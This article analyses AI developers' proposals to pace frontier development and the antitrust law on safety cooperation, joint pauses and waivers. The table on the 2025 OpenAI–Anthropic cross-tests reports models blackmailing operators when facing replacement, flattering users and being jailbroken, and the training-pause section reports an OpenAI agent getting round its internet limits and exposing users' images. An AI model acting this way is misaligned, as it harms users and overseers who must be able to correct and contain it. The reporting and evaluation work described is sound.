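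The 14-day wait is much weaker. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for argument's sake that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

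Anthropic may have chosen a short wait because its rivals had promised none. If so, the gap between 14 days and 60 roughly shows how much restraint it thinks it can sustain alone. Amodei now says only a law can ensure that every developer complies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that established developers would end up writing such a law and shutting out newcomers.

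Altman and Brockman published their proposals a few hours after Amodei. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

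That pause followed several security incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access and exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). The Chinese news site, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI's proposals were less detailed than Anthropic's and gave government no role.

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

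*perplexity = exp(−(log p<sub>1</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>) / N)*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th of *N* pieces of text, based on the pieces before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely pieces. Better models have lower scores. But the score depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into pieces, and Pachocki conceded that it is hard to compare between developers. It also doesn't measure abilities that a model gains by reasoning step by step. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore be difficult to apply to rivals and fairly easy to evade.

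OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. This pledge sounds at least as strong as the Charter clause, but OpenAI again did not name any event that would oblige it to stop, or anyone else who could decide that it must.

Anthropic's postponed training run will be an earlier test. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic will decide what counts as satisfactory, but METR's staff are now inside the company and may be able to tell the public whether Anthropic delayed the run until the safety work was done.

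## Can competitors lawfully cooperate on safety or agree to slow down?

AI developers in the United States can lawfully test each other's models, warn each other about threats and write safety standards together, as long as they don't use this work to limit competition. An agreement to slow down is far riskier, because courts usually find it illegal for competitors to agree to produce less, whatever their reasons. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 called for both kinds of cooperation, and six days later four customers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals.

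### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's API, and they relaxed some of the filters outside the models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

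| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Obeying the operator's rules when a user tries to override them | Claude did about as well as o3, or slightly better |
| OpenAI | Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | Claude declined up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less but made more mistakes |
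| Anthropic | Refusing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped much more readily than Claude or o3 |
| Anthropic | Avoiding flattery and undue agreement with users | Every model except o3 had some trouble |
| Anthropic | Behaviour in staged scenarios where the model faces replacement | Every model sometimes tried to blackmail its operator |

The results don't show which company's models were safer overall, because each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew less about how to set up the other's. A rival's tests are useful mainly because they may catch faults the developer hadn't thought to look for. Both companies also published some results that were unflattering to themselves. Anthropic, for example, found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models.

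The arrangement survived Anthropic's decision to withdraw OpenAI's general API access on 1 August, between the tests and their publication.

The exercise covered only models already available to the public. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the companies may have feared regulators would object to tests of unreleased models. Commercial secrecy could explain this limit just as well, since access to an unreleased model would show a rival what a developer is about to sell.

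Developers can now do much of the testing of rivals' models without the rivals' cooperation. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour, and ran it on 14 models from several companies. Musk proposed in September 2026 that developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This could catch faults before they reach the public, but it would also show developers their rivals' plans and release dates. An independent evaluator such as METR could run the same tests and keep that information confidential.

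### What are the developers planning together?

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broad agreement to slow development, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. The three companies already shared information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

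The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had also been discussing an industry standards body since before Amodei's essay. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

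*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House considered a similar watchdog that month. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, says that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

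The founders of the proposed body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or who could join. They did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of freely downloadable models.

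Industry standards bodies are common and usually lawful, but competitors can misuse them. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit learned that an American fire-safety association was about to approve a plastic alternative. They signed up more than 200 new members to vote against it, and the proposal lost by four votes. A plastic conduit maker sued and won. The steel companies argued that they should be excused because many local governments adopted the association's code as law, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1988.

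SAFA could create a similar problem if its founders set tests that suited their own models or were too expensive for smaller companies. Open membership, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the risk. Government supervision would also reduce it, but SAFA, unlike FINRA, would have none. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, which is partly why courts give FINRA some protection from antitrust claims.

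Cooperation among rivals can also harm the companies they leave out. Anthropic gave members of a security consortium, Project Glasswing, exclusive access to a model called Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis arguing that this could break antitrust law. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason for limiting access to a model that is very good at finding such flaws, but excluded security companies may lose business to the members.

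### What does the Sherman Act forbid?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. A section 1 claim also requires an agreement, so a developer that slows down on its own doesn't break this law.

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three stages:

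1. The person suing must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market.
2. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. If they succeed, the person suing must show that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, or automatically, including price-fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output. Whoever sues doesn't have to prove that prices rose, and good intentions are not a defense.

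Whether a court applies the rule of reason or the *per se* rule often decides the case. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, found in 2009 that courts had dismissed at the first stage 97% of the recent rule-of-reason cases he studied, and the *per se* rule has no such stage.

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output because this has much the same effect as fixing prices. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread rises, even if they never discuss it. An agreement among AI developers to stop training or releasing new models looks similar. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a plain restriction of output.

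The government has also challenged companies for jointly slowing innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to jointly hold back such work.

Unlike the bakers' agreement, a pause in AI training might let companies sell more of their existing products while they delay new ones. Developers are short of compute, and chips no longer used to train a new model could serve more customers of existing models. But the companies would still have agreed to stop competing on quality, which was also the complaint against the carmakers.

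Judges are also cautious about applying the *per se* rule to unfamiliar arrangements, and no court has ruled on an AI safety pause. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A court could well judge such a pause under the rule of reason, but the developers would still need a defence that antitrust law accepts.

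### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. When the Justice Department sued, the society replied that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, including safer ones, so the society couldn't ask a court to make an exception for engineering. The Court reached this conclusion without having to find that the society was insincere or that cheap bridges were safe.

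This is a problem for AI developers because the usual argument for a joint pause is that competition makes them careless. A court following *Professional Engineers* could accept all the claims about danger in Amodei's essay and still reject them as a defence.

The developers would do better to argue that a particular arrangement helps competition. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model. A shared test could give them reliable information and make them more willing to buy from a new or little-known company, and the developers would then compete to do well on it. This defence suits testing and standards, but it is much harder to use for a general slowdown, which gives customers nothing new to compare.

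The developers could also point out that the society's rule in the engineers' case covered every project, dangerous or not, while a pause could apply only to a model that had failed a specific test. This difference might help show that they had chosen the least harmful method, but it would not by itself overcome the Court's objection to weighing public safety against competition.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, distinguishes a promise to slow down together from joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. Amodei has proposed measures of both kinds for developers in democratic countries. He proposes checkpoints, under which a model that gained a dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before further development or release. These resemble a safety standard, although a checkpoint that halted development would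 also limit output. He also proposes a limit on computing power for training, which would restrict all of these developers whether or not their models were dangerous.

### Four ways to organise a pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, published a detailed plan for coordinated pauses. Developers would test new models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop developing similar models. Work would resume once the developers had studied the danger and met agreed safety conditions.

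The plan has four versions, which carry different legal risks.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each developer | Uncertain |
| Formal agreement | The developers, under terms they have all accepted | High |
| Legal duty | The government | Low, if the law clearly requires the pause |

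The shared auditor can still raise the problem, even though no developer signs anything with a competitor, because courts can find an agreement among competitors who deal only through someone else. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each was reluctant to do so unless its rivals did too, and the retailer passed assurances between them. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another.

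Developers using a shared auditor would be in a similar position if each signed only because the others were signing. Felstead considers this arrangement easier to defend than a formal agreement, but notes that one company's failed test would still force another to stop work.

Developers in a race have good reason to distrust a pause that nobody can check or enforce. The features that would make it trustworthy are also evidence that they made an agreement:

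- A written trigger tells each developer when its rivals will stop. It also gives a court the terms of the deal.
- Notification lets the others respond to a failed test. It also creates a record of competitors exchanging sensitive information.
- Verification assures each company that the others have stopped, and makes it hard to argue that each was acting alone.
- A penalty discourages cheating, but few companies accept penalties under an arrangement they consider optional.

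The law therefore treats a vague pause, which probably wouldn't work, more kindly than a firm one.

Developers might avoid some of this by relying on public information. Suppose METR published a finding that one company's model had failed a test, and the company stopped work on it. Each of the other companies could read the finding and decide on its own to stop too. Section 1 doesn't forbid a company to react to what its rivals are visibly doing, even if all of them end up doing the same thing. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, such reactions can sometimes sustain a slower pace, provided each company would detect the others' racing soon enough. But any developer could resume work at any time, and executives who discussed the arrangement privately would risk turning it into an agreement.

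### Did Amodei's essay create an illegal agreement?

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products and so made the subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

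The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It relies on public statements and press reports, without any leaked documents, as Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes. The statements in dispute came within four days:

| Date in September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | Amodei proposes pacing AI development and asks for an antitrust waiver. Altman, Musk and Hassabis express support |
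| 14 | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a new law |
| 15 | Lehane confirms the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

The subscribers argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew coordination might be illegal, and that the companies then went ahead without one. They call the arrangement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They trace the coordination to July, when the leaders and employees of several developers signed the statement about pacing.

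The companies' most promising defence is that they never agreed to slow down. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. The subscribers can point to more than similar behaviour, because the executives publicly supported each other, but agreeing with a rival's opinion is different from promising to act on it. Altman's clearest promise was to admit outside evaluators, and Musk expected research to continue at much the same speed. None of the executives named a date, a limit or a model that they would hold back.

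The subscribers can answer that competitors can make a deal without signing anything or meeting in secret. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a company that prints advertising inserts, told investors on a call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. But the FTC acted under its own statute, which can cover an offer that nobody accepts, while Section 1 requires acceptance.

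Asking for a waiver is poor evidence of guilt, because a cautious company might well ask when it doesn't know whether a plan is lawful. Companies would stop consulting regulators if courts treated every question as an admission of wrongdoing. Altman's decision not to wait also proves little, because he was talking about consistent safety requirements, not a limit on speed.

The companies have several other likely defences:

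- They kept releasing new models throughout the autumn.
- The subscribers would have to show what they lost. Nobody knows how good Claude or Grok would have been by now without the alleged agreement, or what it would have cost.
- Companies have a right to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. This would protect Amodei's appeal for new laws, but not a private agreement to slow down in the meantime.

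The subscribers could present OpenAI's training pause in September and Anthropic's postponed training run as the slowdown they complained about. Each company can reply that it acted for its own reasons.

The claim that the four companies agreed to slow down looks weak on the public evidence. It could look stronger if the private talks covered the pace of development as well as safety. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the companies taking part in those talks. The subscribers can demand documents about the talks if the case gets past its first stage. A ruling on whether the case can go to trial is unlikely before 2027.

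### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI thinks its current talks don't need a waiver, and Lehane compared them to airlines helping each other with safety. The two companies disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was defending discussions about safety, while Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate on pace, which he recognised was legally difficult.

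Several current and former officials agree with Lehane about ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, also thinks the existing rules are adequate, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that on 17 September Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with concerns and said none had asked.

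As early as April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team discussed information-sharing among AI companies every day (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026), a much bigger request than a waiver for conversations.

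FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objects to the companies seeking new regulation and an exemption at the same time. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Large developers can spread the cost of complying with new rules over much more revenue than a start-up can. If they also helped write the rules under an exemption, they could increase that advantage.

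Some smaller companies share this concern. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his biggest competitors writing them. Cohere has a commercial interest in the argument, though excluded competitors are also the most likely to notice an unfair standard.

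Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The companies could certainly benefit from an exemption, because a joint slowdown would cut their spending on training and preserve the leaders' positions. But a company can prefer rules that suit it and still sincerely fear the technology. A ruse doesn't easily explain why Anthropic postponed a training run and let METR into its offices without an exemption.

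The best argument for a waiver is the risk of private lawsuits. The Justice Department can decide not to prosecute a useful agreement, but that doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general. *Buist* began the day after Woodward's friendly remarks. Damages can also be large. If a court found that 10 million people paying $20 a month had lost 5% of the value of their subscriptions for a year, their loss would be $120 million. The law would triple that to $360 million, and each company in the agreement could be liable for all of it.

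Felstead argues that this threat can deter useful cooperation even if the companies would eventually win in court. His argument is persuasive for a pause and for joint tests of unreleased models. It is weaker for ordinary safety talks, since three of the largest developers have held them without a waiver. A waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't solve the main problem, because developers would still be legally exposed as soon as they agreed to slow down.

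### What about European law?

A US waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement.

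An agreement can be exempt from the ban if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint safety research could meet these conditions more easily than a general slowdown.

Companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements with competitors are lawful since 2004, when the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the only informal safe harbour for competitors' standards since then covers sustainability. The Commission can still issue informal guidance letters on new questions, but they don't bind the courts.

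### Exemptions, guidance and a duty to pause

The main proposals differ in whether they would permit a slowdown and whether they would stop private lawsuits.

| Proposal | Would it permit a joint slowdown? | Would it stop private lawsuits? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Schiff exemption | No | Yes, over the information-sharing it covers | Not law |
| New guidance from the Justice Department and FTC | Possibly, in limited cases | No, though courts might give it some weight | Under consideration |
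| Changes to the law on joint research | Yes, for pauses linked to a specific risk | It would limit them | A proposal by Felstead |
| A legal duty to slow down or pause | Yes | Largely | In a draft bill |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a place for the exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It resembles a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. The exemption would make it legally safer for OpenAI to warn Anthropic about a rogue agent, but wouldn't let the two companies agree on how fast to build new agents.

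Guidance would be quicker to produce and easier to change. The Justice Department and FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed the withdrawal. The agencies asked for ideas for a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May. In September, Woodward said the government was also considering an update to its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information.

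Simply restoring the old guidelines would do little to help the largest developers. One of the guidelines' "safety zones" covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. AI Central reports that the research group ICLE has suggested a limit of 25% for joint research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive most business spending on models, so a collaboration among them would far exceed either limit. They would need guidance specific to safety work.

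A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge a particular plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins points to existing options of this kind and thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the waiver debate suggests. A review would suit a joint testing programme with clear rules, but it can't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

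In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, published anonymous answers from a group of antitrust specialists in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a special exemption, and several wanted guidance or prompt business reviews. One cited *Professional Engineers* to warn that agencies shouldn't start accepting less competition in exchange for other social benefits, because companies would soon ask them to consider many more such benefits.

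Felstead would instead amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes allowing temporary restrictions that respond to a demonstrated risk, under a public process that officials could review.

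The government may also have a suitable power already under the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to help national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Slowing AI development would be a much less natural use, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

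A legal duty would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers that obeyed it would be following the law rather than a deal among themselves. A bill now in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, comes close to creating such a duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft of the Act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. The department could also block the release of a dangerous model.

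The bill has bipartisan support, but by 4 December its sponsors had published only a discussion draft. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt development, while most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law.
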